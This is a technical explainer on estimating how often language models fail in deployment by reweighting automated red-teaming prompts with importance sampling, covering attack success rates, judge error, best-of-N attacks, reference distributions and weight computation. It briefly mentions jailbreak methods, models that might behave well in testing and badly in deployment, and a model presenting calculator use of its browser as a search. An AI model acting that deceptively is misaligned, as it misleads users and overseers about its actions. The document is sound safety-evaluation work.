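# Estimating failure probabilities from automated red-teaming by importance sampling

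## Attack success rates and failure probabilities

Red-teaming a language model means looking for prompts that make it misbehave, for instance by giving dangerous instructions or leaking private data. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the prompts. The test produces a set of failures and an attack success rate, which is how often the program's attempts caused a failure. Developers also want to know how often ordinary users will encounter the same failures, which can't be inferred from the attack success rate alone. Importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating the probabilities of rare events, can estimate this from the red-teaming results if one can compute how likely the program and ordinary users each were to write each prompt.

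*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) is an early example of the set-up. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive text scored the answers. The experiment found tens of thousands of offensive replies. From here on, the chatbot is the *target model*, the question-writing model is the *attacker*, and the classifier is the *judge*. A judge can also be a simple rule or another language model. A *failure* is any response that the judge marks as having the unwanted property.

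Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token after another. The same numbers give a probability to any text at all, including text that somebody else wrote:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, a three-token text whose tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02 has probability 0.001. Real prompts are longer and have much smaller probabilities, but when the attacker is a language model, we can still compute the exact probability of every prompt it might write.

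### Two averages of the same thing

Let f(x) be the chance that the target's response to prompt x is a failure. Most deployed models pick their tokens partly at random, so f(x) often lies strictly between 0 and 1. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured it directly, sending each of 384 attacks to a target 50 times. Many of the attacks hardly ever worked, while others worked a good deal more often. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, f(x) is 0 or 1, and the prompts with f(x) = 1 make up the set of failing cases, S. (With random responses, S contains pairs of a prompt and a response.)

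Now take two distributions over prompts. The *attacker distribution*, q, describes the prompts that the attacker actually produces. The *reference distribution*, p, is a specified distribution of user prompts, and choosing it is a problem of its own. Summing over all prompts x:

attack success rate = Σ q(x) f(x)

failure probability μ = Σ p(x) f(x)

In practice, a red-teamer reports the share of the attacker's prompts that led to a failure, which estimates the probability that a prompt drawn from the attacker causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) poses the problem of estimating the failure probability under a formally specified input distribution. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property on inputs from that distribution, even when the property is too rare for random sampling to catch.

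The two sums have only f in common, so either can be near 1 while the other is near 0. Suppose a target fails on every request written in one odd style, which makes up a millionth of user prompts, and on nothing else. An attacker that uses this style in 90% of its prompts has a success rate of 90%, while μ is 10⁻⁶. Or suppose the target fails on 5% of user prompts, all in a language that the attacker never writes. The success rate may then be zero, although μ is 0.05.

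Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the second point in general form. The failures might all sit in a region that has almost no probability under the test distribution and almost all of it in deployment, so a clean test puts no upper bound on the deployment rate unless one adds an assumption linking the two. The assumption is not a safe one. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the attack prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.)

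A high success rate is also poor evidence about which models are safe. Kaur considers an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the target is acceptable improve by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of unsafe ones, five failures in a row improve the odds by less than that single failure did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes from practice that red-teamers who find no risks have not shown that the risks are low, and that their results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

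### Comparing success rates

Even two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Comparing the underlying probabilities has to make sense, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates have to be valid measurements of those probabilities.

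One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.31. For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings of the target model, used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392, and had only that one judged. For Greedy Coordinate Gradient, they took a single response. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, so the comparison may have measured little more than the number of tries. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, with no attack added, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat at a very random setting. At least one response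 counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

Judge errors can distort measured attack success rates. If a judge catches a fraction TPR of the true failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless responses, a target with true failure rate α will have an average measured rate of TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge misses failures more often than it wrongly flags harmless responses on the first target, and does the opposite on the second.

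By the same formula, the judge's errors matter more when failures are rare. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the measured rate is about 10⁻³, and almost all of it is error. Estimating μ more precisely won't remove this error, because μ includes every response the judge flags, correctly or not.

### Success within N tries

The 392 tries do measure something useful, the chance that a determined attacker eventually gets through. This is usually written as ASR@N, the share of a list of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It can rise a lot even if the attacker only repeats the same requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answered each request once, always taking its most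 probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from fewer in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their estimator, SABER, assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests with no successful attempt after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is one of the two parameters (and unrelated to the α above). From 100 tries on each of 159 requests, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate instead gave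 an average error of 12.04 points. That method assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed.

The ranking of attacks can also change with N, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only scrambles letters and capitalization had a lower success rate at first than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but a higher one by the fifteenth attempt.

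ASR@N is the right quantity for assessing the risk from a patient adversary with a fixed aim. It does not estimate the failure probability μ, which weights each prompt by how often users send it and counts only one response per prompt. A target can have an ASR@1000 near 100% and a very small μ because hardly anyone sends the requests used to measure ASR.

### The cost of plain sampling

If μ is what one wants, the natural plan is to forget about attackers, draw n prompts from p, and report the share that fail. This estimate is right on average. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/n, so its standard error relative to μ itself is

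√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ) for small μ.

The precision of the estimate depends only on the expected number of failures, nμ, and an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) gives the example of a probability of 10⁻⁶, which takes 10⁸ samples to estimate to within 10%. Biondini also simulates 100,000 runs of a random walk equivalent to 100 tosses of a fair coin, and none has more than 75 heads. The true probability of 85 or more heads is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, but the simulation is too small to distinguish this from a probability a million times larger.

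Failure probabilities this small matter because models are deployed at such large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, even a million queries a day will produce one failure a day on average.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability μ is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when μ is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For a language model with no failures on 520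 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur gets an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is still far above one in a million.

The table below gives the chance that a test finds no failures. The entries down to 10⁻⁵ match Kaur's, and the last row uses the same formula.

| μ | Prompts needed for 10% relative error | No failures in 520 prompts | No failures in 10,000 | No failures in 100,000 |
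|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 59.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

All of this assumes independent draws from p, but red-team prompts are usually neither independent nor drawn from p. Prompts that share a template tend to fail together. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction that Kaur uses reduces them to the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each adapted to the last, as a single trial.

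Plain sampling is possible on very small models. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion (2³²) random inputs through transformers of one to four layers to get reference values for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Even with that many samples, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times, giving a relative error near 50%. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) still describe plain sampling as infeasible over the same range.

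### Importance sampling and KL divergence

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution q under which failures are common, and weights each failing prompt x by p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The weights correct for q producing failures more often than p does, so the average over many prompts converges to μ, the failure probability under p.

An attacker is a ready-made candidate for q. How well it serves depends on how its prompts are spread compared with the failures that users would meet, and the standard measure of such a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions a and b,

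KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) ln(a(x)/b(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of distribution a from distribution b is the average, over outcomes drawn from a, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under a divided by its probability under b. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping a and b can change the value substantially.

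Suppose a target has two kinds of failure, insults and leaks of private data, and that each accounts for half of the failures in ordinary use. Call this half-and-half distribution p_S. An attacker that produces nothing but failures, 90% of them insults and 10% leaks, has

KL(p_S‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(q‖p_S) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The upper line is the *forward* divergence and the lower one is the *reverse*. If the attacker specializes until only one in a thousand of the failures it finds is a leak, the forward divergence rises to 2.76 nats, but the reverse rises only to 0.69. If the attacker stops finding leaks altogether, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse reaches only ln 2, or 0.693. Training an attacker to keep the reverse divergence small therefore penalizes it very little for missing half of the failures,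 and reweighting its prompts cannot recover them.

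## Choosing the reference distribution of user prompts

The failure probability μ depends on both the target model and the reference distribution p. Suppose a target fails on one legal question in a thousand and on nothing else. If legal questions make up half of the prompts at a law firm and a thousandth of the prompts to a general chatbot, μ is 5 × 10⁻⁴ at the firm and 10⁻⁶ for the chatbot. An estimate of μ is therefore ambiguous unless p is stated.

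Reweighting an attacker's prompts requires two things of p. First, p should resemble real use, since otherwise μ has little to do with what users will encounter. Second, we must be able to compute p(x) for any prompt x the attacker writes, because the importance weight is p(x)/q(x). Plain sampling has only the first requirement, because it uses draws from p but not their probabilities. Most candidates for p meet one requirement well and the other poorly.

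### Synthetic prompts

The simplest choice draws every token independently. If pᵢ is the distribution for position i, then

p(x) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_k(x_k),

which takes no effort to compute. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions of this kind in their experiments on small transformers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the research group behind that work, gives samples. One distribution produces random hexadecimal characters, another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation, and a third produces English words in no particular order. Nobody writes to a chatbot like this. ARC chose independent tokens because one of its estimation methods requires them and another is easier to run with them, and it wanted to compare methods, for which realism matters less.

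A template with variable slots comes closer to real requests. For example, "Write a [tone] email to my [recipient] about [topic]", with 20 tones, 50 recipients and 1,000 topics, gives a million possible prompts, each with probability 10⁻⁶ if the slots are filled uniformly at random. This works for attackers that only choose how to fill the slots, as in experiments with the cross-entropy method. But an attacker that writes freely will almost never produce a prompt that fits the template. Prompts that don't fit have p(x) = 0 and so get zero weight. If none fit, the estimate of μ is zero however many failures the attacker finds.

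A pretrained language model fully meets the second demand. It gives every text a probability above zero, provided that p keeps the unlikely next tokens, which many chat products cut off. But pretraining mostly teaches a model to continue web pages, books and code, and chat messages are only a small part of the training text. Starting the text with an introduction that says a message to a chatbot follows will make the samples look more like user prompts, but it doesn't ensure that their frequencies are right.

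Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built p from a language model in a different way. Their method, RareTrap, uses the embeddings of an openly available "surrogate" model, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. RareTrap draws a random point from a low-dimensional Gaussian distribution, projects it to one location in the embedding space for each position in the prompt, and picks the token nearest each location. This gives an explicit distribution over prompts that can be used on a target that only returns text. The distribution isn't based on what users write, so Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The estimates also varied substantially with the choice of surrogate.

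### Logs of real conversations

Logs meet the first demand better than anything else because they record real use, though only from the recent past. They fail the second because they can't give us the probability of a new prompt. In a log of N different prompts, each has a frequency of 1/N and every other prompt has a frequency of zero. A new attack prompt of thirty words will almost certainly not appear even among billions of logged prompts, and we can't infer from its absence whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁴⁰. Its importance weight is proportional to that probability, so it is just as uncertain.

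One can still sample from the logs directly, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They pick user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool. The study drew on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic, conversations with attachments, and all users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so p is the distribution of the remaining traffic only.

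After each release, Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

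These are good forecasts, but for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from p. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and then conversations from its own deployment. The set-up was the same both times, so any difference in failure rates had to come from the prompts. This difference alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. The larger errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the production system. So a p that was a few months out of date caused a modest error, at least for failures common enough to be counted.

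Estimates were somewhat less accurate when p was older and came from a different population of users. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Estimates that started from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. This matters because labs usually can't share private user conversations with outside evaluators, as OpenAI points out in a companion post.

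Like all plain sampling, this approach can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. That would be importance sampling with the log as p, which works because every logged conversation has a known frequency. This would require fewer generated replies, but it could only reweight prompts already in the log.

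### Fitting a model to the logs

One can train a language model on the user messages in the logs and use it as p. The model can assign a probability to any prompt an attacker writes, including prompts that don't appear in the logs. Its typical samples will look like typical user messages, but its probabilities for rare prompts are less reliable.

Training of this kind raises the average log-probability of the logged prompts, which is equivalent to lowering the forward divergence KL(p_true‖p_fit), where p_true is the distribution of real prompts and p_fit is the model. The average counts each kind of prompt in proportion to its frequency. Suppose that one kind makes up a share ε of real traffic, that the model gives it only a tenth of that share, and that the model gets everything else right apart from scaling it up slightly to compensate. The divergence is then

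ε ln 10 + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − ε/10)) ≈ 1.4ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, the tenfold error raises the expected log loss by about 1.4 millionths of a nat per prompt, so correcting it would barely improve the training objective. Testing is also unlikely to reveal it, because a million held-out prompts contain one such prompt on average. Yet these prompts matter most for a well-tested target, whose developers have had ample chance to find and fix the common failures.

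The error passes to μ undiminished. Say an attacker writes 1,000 prompts and 500 of them cause failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each failing prompt have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the attacker and 4 × 10⁻²⁶ in real traffic. Each then has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is

μ ≈ (500 × 4 × 10⁻⁶)/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

If the fitted model instead gives the failing prompts a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁵, every weight is ten times larger and the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. At a million prompts a day, that means twenty failures a day instead of two. Collecting more attack prompts doesn't help, because it only narrows the error bars around the wrong estimate.

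In general, as long as real users could send every prompt that the model could produce,

μ_fit / μ_true = the average of p_fit(x)/p_true(x) over failures drawn from p_S,

where p_S is the true distribution of failures. The model's accuracy on prompts that don't fail has no effect at all. Errors that merely shift probability from one failing prompt to another cancel out, but a shared bias does not, and a large bias can build up from small ones. The probability of a prompt is a product over its tokens, so if the model overstates each token's probability by 8%, a thirty-token prompt comes out ten times too likely (1.08³⁰ ≈ 10).

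A developer with large logs can check for some of this. If the failures the attacker found all share a recognizable feature, such as a rare word or a particular language, the developer can count how often that feature occurs in the logs and compare the count with the fitted model's prediction. Counting doesn't require any replies from the target, so it can cover far more prompts than a simulation could. It won't help with failures that share no such feature.

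### Simulated users

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Many simulators are chat models instructed to play a user, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained specifically as users, including UserLM-8b. It reports that GPT-4o's score in simulated coding and math conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% with these more realistic users. Changing p alone therefore raised the share of the score that GPT-4o missed from about a quarter to over two fifths, and these were common failures, which are the easiest to estimate.

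Simulators can also misrepresent particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users brought out different failures than human users did, and were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A p based on such a simulator could be about right on average but wrong about the failures these speakers encounter.

Realistic single prompts aren't enough to make a whole conversation realistic either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes models trained to write prompts that are hard to tell apart from WildChat's. When Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a target, was given one of these models as a tool, its transcripts were no harder to distinguish from real ones than without it. The evidence suggested that the main giveaways were the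 harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

Generators like these bring a computational problem too. Each one writes a prompt x to match a description d, so the probability of the prompt is a sum over all the descriptions that could have led to it:

p(x) = Σ p(d) p(x | d).

One can compute the sum exactly over a fixed list of a few hundred descriptions or personas, but can only approximate it if another model writes the descriptions freely, because there are then far too many terms. A simulator that runs on a closed model may not return probabilities at all.

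For conversations of several turns, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, suggest defining p as the joint distribution of the simulator's prompts and the target's responses. A user who gets a bad answer will write a different second message from one who gets a good answer, so two targets that face the same simulator will receive different prompts from the second turn on.

In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce ran an evaluation in which 157 simulated users in mental health crises, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors. Transluce used data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios (2026) reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that the two companies scanned user chats and shared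 anonymized patterns, but no conversations. Transluce also used such data, human labeling and automated diagnostics to validate the simulators and judges. These methods check whether the inputs look right, while OpenAI's more demanding check compared predicted failure rates with the rates that followed.

If the 50,000 conversations were divided evenly, each variant would have about 650. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. By the rule of three, a variant with no cases in 650 conversations has a rate below about 0.5%. This assumes the conversations are independent, but each simulated user appears about four times per variant. If a given user always got the same result, there would be only 157 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 1.9%. This resolution is enough for behaviors such as reinforcing delusions or mania, which the newest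 models did in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for some older ones.

These percentages are also conditional on the user being in crisis, and Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases. Estimating a failure probability for all traffic would require multiplying the percentages by the share of real conversations that resemble the simulated ones.

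### Users who adapt or attack

All of these choices treat p as fixed, but users change what they ask for when a new model has new abilities. OpenAI lists this as a major concern about its own method. Outdated prompts had only a small effect in the GPT-5 series, which is somewhat reassuring, but Williams and colleagues caution that this does not show what would happen if a model's abilities jumped suddenly. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

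Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes testing whether a simulator adapts as people do by training it only on conversations with a good assistant and then pairing it with a bad one. A faithful simulator should show about as much frustration with the bad assistant as human users did. A simulator that passes can cover some adaptation within a conversation, but it can't predict what new requests people will make next year.

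Deliberate attackers are a harder case, because they choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. When somebody posts a working jailbreak online, its frequency can go from almost nothing to thousands of uses a day, even though the model hasn't changed. An estimate of μ that was correct the month before is then far too low.

Evaluators can report several failure probabilities, each for a different population, such as programmers, teenagers, or speakers of a particular dialect. With importance sampling, adding a population requires no further queries to the target, because the attacker's prompts and the judge's verdicts stay the same and only p(x) changes in the weights. The estimates won't be equally accurate, however, since an attacker that covers one population's failures well may miss those of another.

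Another response is to include the attackers in p. If a share ε of prompts comes from malicious users, then

μ = (1 − ε) μ_ordinary + ε μ_malicious.

Suppose that ordinary prompts fail with probability 10⁻⁷ and malicious ones with probability 0.05. If one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, μ is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, and malicious prompts account for 98% of it. They would account for half of it even if only one prompt in 500,000 were malicious. μ therefore depends almost entirely on the malicious fraction ε, which is hard to know and can change suddenly. It is better to publish the two probabilities separately so that readers can put in their own ε. Even then, μ_malicious only describes attackers who use today's methods. For an attacker who keeps trying until something works, the chance of success within N tries is more relevant.

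The last option is to make p deliberately broad instead of trying to match the deployment distribution. ARC proposes this for models that might behave well in training and badly in deployment, using an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input that could occur in deployment. In principle, such a p can guarantee an upper bound on the true failure probability. If p_wide(x) is at least c times p_true(x) for every prompt x, then μ_true is at most μ_wide/c. For example, if c = 1/1,000 and μ_wide = 10⁻⁹, the true failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶.

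Against a deliberate attacker, though, c becomes extremely small. Suppose the attacker sends the same twenty-token prompt every time. If p_wide draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, that prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and c can be no larger. A language model as p_wide would give the prompt a higher probability, but usually one still far too low for the bound to be useful. A wide p works better as a stress test. Any failure found under it is a real failure, and developers can compare models under the same p. Eshra and colleagues take this view of their surrogate distributions, arguing that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under all of them.

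## Reweighting an attacker's prompts

With p chosen, an evaluator needs three things for each prompt the attacker writes: the judge's verdict, the prompt's probability under p, and its probability under q. Suppose the attacker writes n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the target's response to xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The importance sampling estimate of μ is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

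Without the factor p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), this would be the attack success rate. With it, the estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over repeated runs is exactly μ. For a given prompt x, y averages f(x), so summing over the prompts that the attacker can write gives

E[y p(x)/q(x)] = Σ q(x) f(x) p(x)/q(x)

= Σ p(x) f(x) = μ.

The last step is valid only if the prompts that the attacker can't write add nothing to μ. This support condition requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x)f(x) is positive. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that q may be zero on prompts that never cause a failure. If q is zero on some prompts that do, the estimate converges to μ minus the probability of the failures the attacker can't produce.

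One response per prompt is enough, even if the target's responses vary from run to run. The prompts don't have to be independent either. An attacker can change its approach after every reply, because each term still has expected value μ as long as its weight uses the q that its prompt was sampled from.

### A worked example

Suppose all prompts fall into three classes. Nearly all user prompts belong to class A, which never causes failures. Users rarely send class B prompts, which occasionally cause failures, and even more rarely send class C prompts, which cause failures half of the time. For simplicity, assume that the attacker and the users choose prompts within each class with the same probabilities, so every prompt in a class has the same weight.

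| Class | Share of user prompts (p) | Failure rate (f) | Share of attacker's prompts (q) | Weight (p/q) | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9989 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.99 | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.00333 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The failure probability μ is 6 × 10⁻⁵. The attack success rate is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 25.3%, about 4,200 times higher. In a typical run of 1,000 attacker prompts, 3 of the 300 B prompts fail and 250 of the 500 C prompts fail, and the estimate is

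μ̂ = (3 × 0.00333 + 250 × 0.0002)/1,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Plain sampling has a variance of μ(1 − μ) ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ per prompt. For the weighted estimate, the variance per prompt is the average of (yw)² minus μ², where w is the weight:

0.003 × 0.00333² + 0.25 × 0.0002² − (6 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻⁸.

That is about 1,500 times less. A relative error of 10% takes about 1,100 attacker prompts, compared with 1.7 million prompts drawn from p.

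Most of the remaining variance comes from class B, although it contributes only a sixth of μ. A run of 1,000 prompts contains about three B failures, and each one moves the estimate by more than 5%. An attacker that wrote 59% B prompts, 41% C prompts and no A prompts would give the lowest possible variance here, 36% below that of the attacker in the table. Its success rate would be only 21%, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily make an attacker better for estimating μ.

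An attacker that wrote only C prompts would succeed 50% of the time, but its estimate would converge to 5 × 10⁻⁵ because it would never produce a B failure. The standard safeguard is to draw a share α of the prompts from p. The combined distribution can then produce every prompt that p can, and no weight can exceed 1/α. Replacing a tenth of the prompts this way raises the variance by only 12% for the attacker in the table. For the attacker that writes only C prompts, the same change makes the estimate unbiased but hardly useful. A B failure would turn up once in a million prompts, with a weight of about 10, so a run of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly still give about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The variance would also be higher than with plain sampling.

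Angell and colleagues apply the same estimator to responses. They fix one request and estimate how often the target gives a harmful answer to it. p is the target's own distribution over responses, and q is the distribution of an "unsafe" copy, which they make by shifting the target's internal activations toward harmful answers. So that every response stays possible under q, they mix some of the target's probabilities into the copy's at each token. They can also use the copy for only the first few tokens and the target for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under p and q and cancel in the weight, which reduces its variance. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

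### Computing the weights

When p and q are both language models, each probability is a product over tokens, and the logarithm of the weight is a difference of two sums:

ln w(x) = Σ ln p(x_t | x_<t) − Σ ln q(x_t | c, x_<t).

Here x_<t stands for the tokens before x_t, and c for the attacker's instructions, such as a description of the failure it should look for. If the log-probabilities sum to −60 under p and −45 under q, the weight is e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Adding logarithms avoids numbers too small for a computer to store, such as the probability of a 400-token prompt whose tokens have an average probability of 0.1. Both sums must include the token that ends the prompt, because without it they give the log-probability of generating any text that begins with the prompt.

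The evaluator has to include the attacker's instructions when scoring a prompt. Without them, the same model would usually give an attack prompt a much lower probability, and the weight would be too large. If the attacker picks its instructions at random from a list, q(x) is a sum over the list, just as p(x) is for a simulator that works from descriptions, so the evaluator has to score each failing prompt once under every instruction. Dividing by the prompt's probability under only the instruction that produced it takes less computation. The estimate is still unbiased if the attacker meets the support condition under each instruction separately, but Owen notes that it has a higher variance.

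In a conversation of several turns, p and q also cover the target's replies. But given the conversation so far, the target's next reply has the same probability whether the user is simulated or an attacker, so these probabilities cancel. The weight is the product, over the user's turns, of p(turn | conversation so far) / q(turn | conversation so far). An evaluator can therefore compute it even if the target is a closed model that returns only text. The evaluator can skip the weights for prompts that didn't cause a failure, since those terms are zero.

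Temperature is easier to get wrong. This setting, T, makes a model's choices more or less random by raising each token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from before this adjustment and before any penalties on particular tokens. A separate setting makes it return the probabilities it actually used for sampling. If the three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.78. If an attacker made thirty such choices and took the most likely token each time, using 0.6 instead of 0.78 would make the weight about 2,900 times too large.

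### Steps that change q

Attack programs often do more than sample from a model. Any step that affects which prompts reach the target also changes q, usually without an error message.

*Top-p truncation* keeps only the most likely next tokens, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and rescales them to sum to one. If the kept tokens add up to exactly 0.9 at each step, a thirty-token prompt with no excluded tokens becomes (1/0.9)³⁰ ≈ 24 times as likely as under the untruncated model. Computing the weights from the truncated probabilities corrects this, but a prompt containing even one excluded token still can't be sampled. Only about 4% of the thirty-token texts that the untruncated model generates would remain possible. Evaluators who want to estimate μ should therefore turn truncation off.

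Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose a program discards ungrammatical and off-topic drafts, and a fifth of all drafts survive. The next prompt sent is then five times as likely to be any given surviving prompt as the model's probability implies, so the weights are five times too large. The evaluator can correct for this by including the discarded drafts in n and counting them as non-failures. But the corrected estimate covers only failures caused by prompts that pass the filter. Users also send ungrammatical prompts, and some of those may cause failures too.

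Removing duplicate prompts can make the estimate too low. A prompt with q(x) = 0.01 should appear about ten times among 1,000 drafts. If the program keeps one copy and n stays at 1,000, the prompt contributes a tenth of what it should. The simplest solution is to keep the duplicates. Otherwise, the evaluator can divide p(x) by the chance that x appears at least once, 1 − (1 − q(x))ⁿ, and sum over the distinct failing prompts. There is no such simple formula when the program removes near-duplicates, because whether it keeps a prompt then depends on the other drafts.

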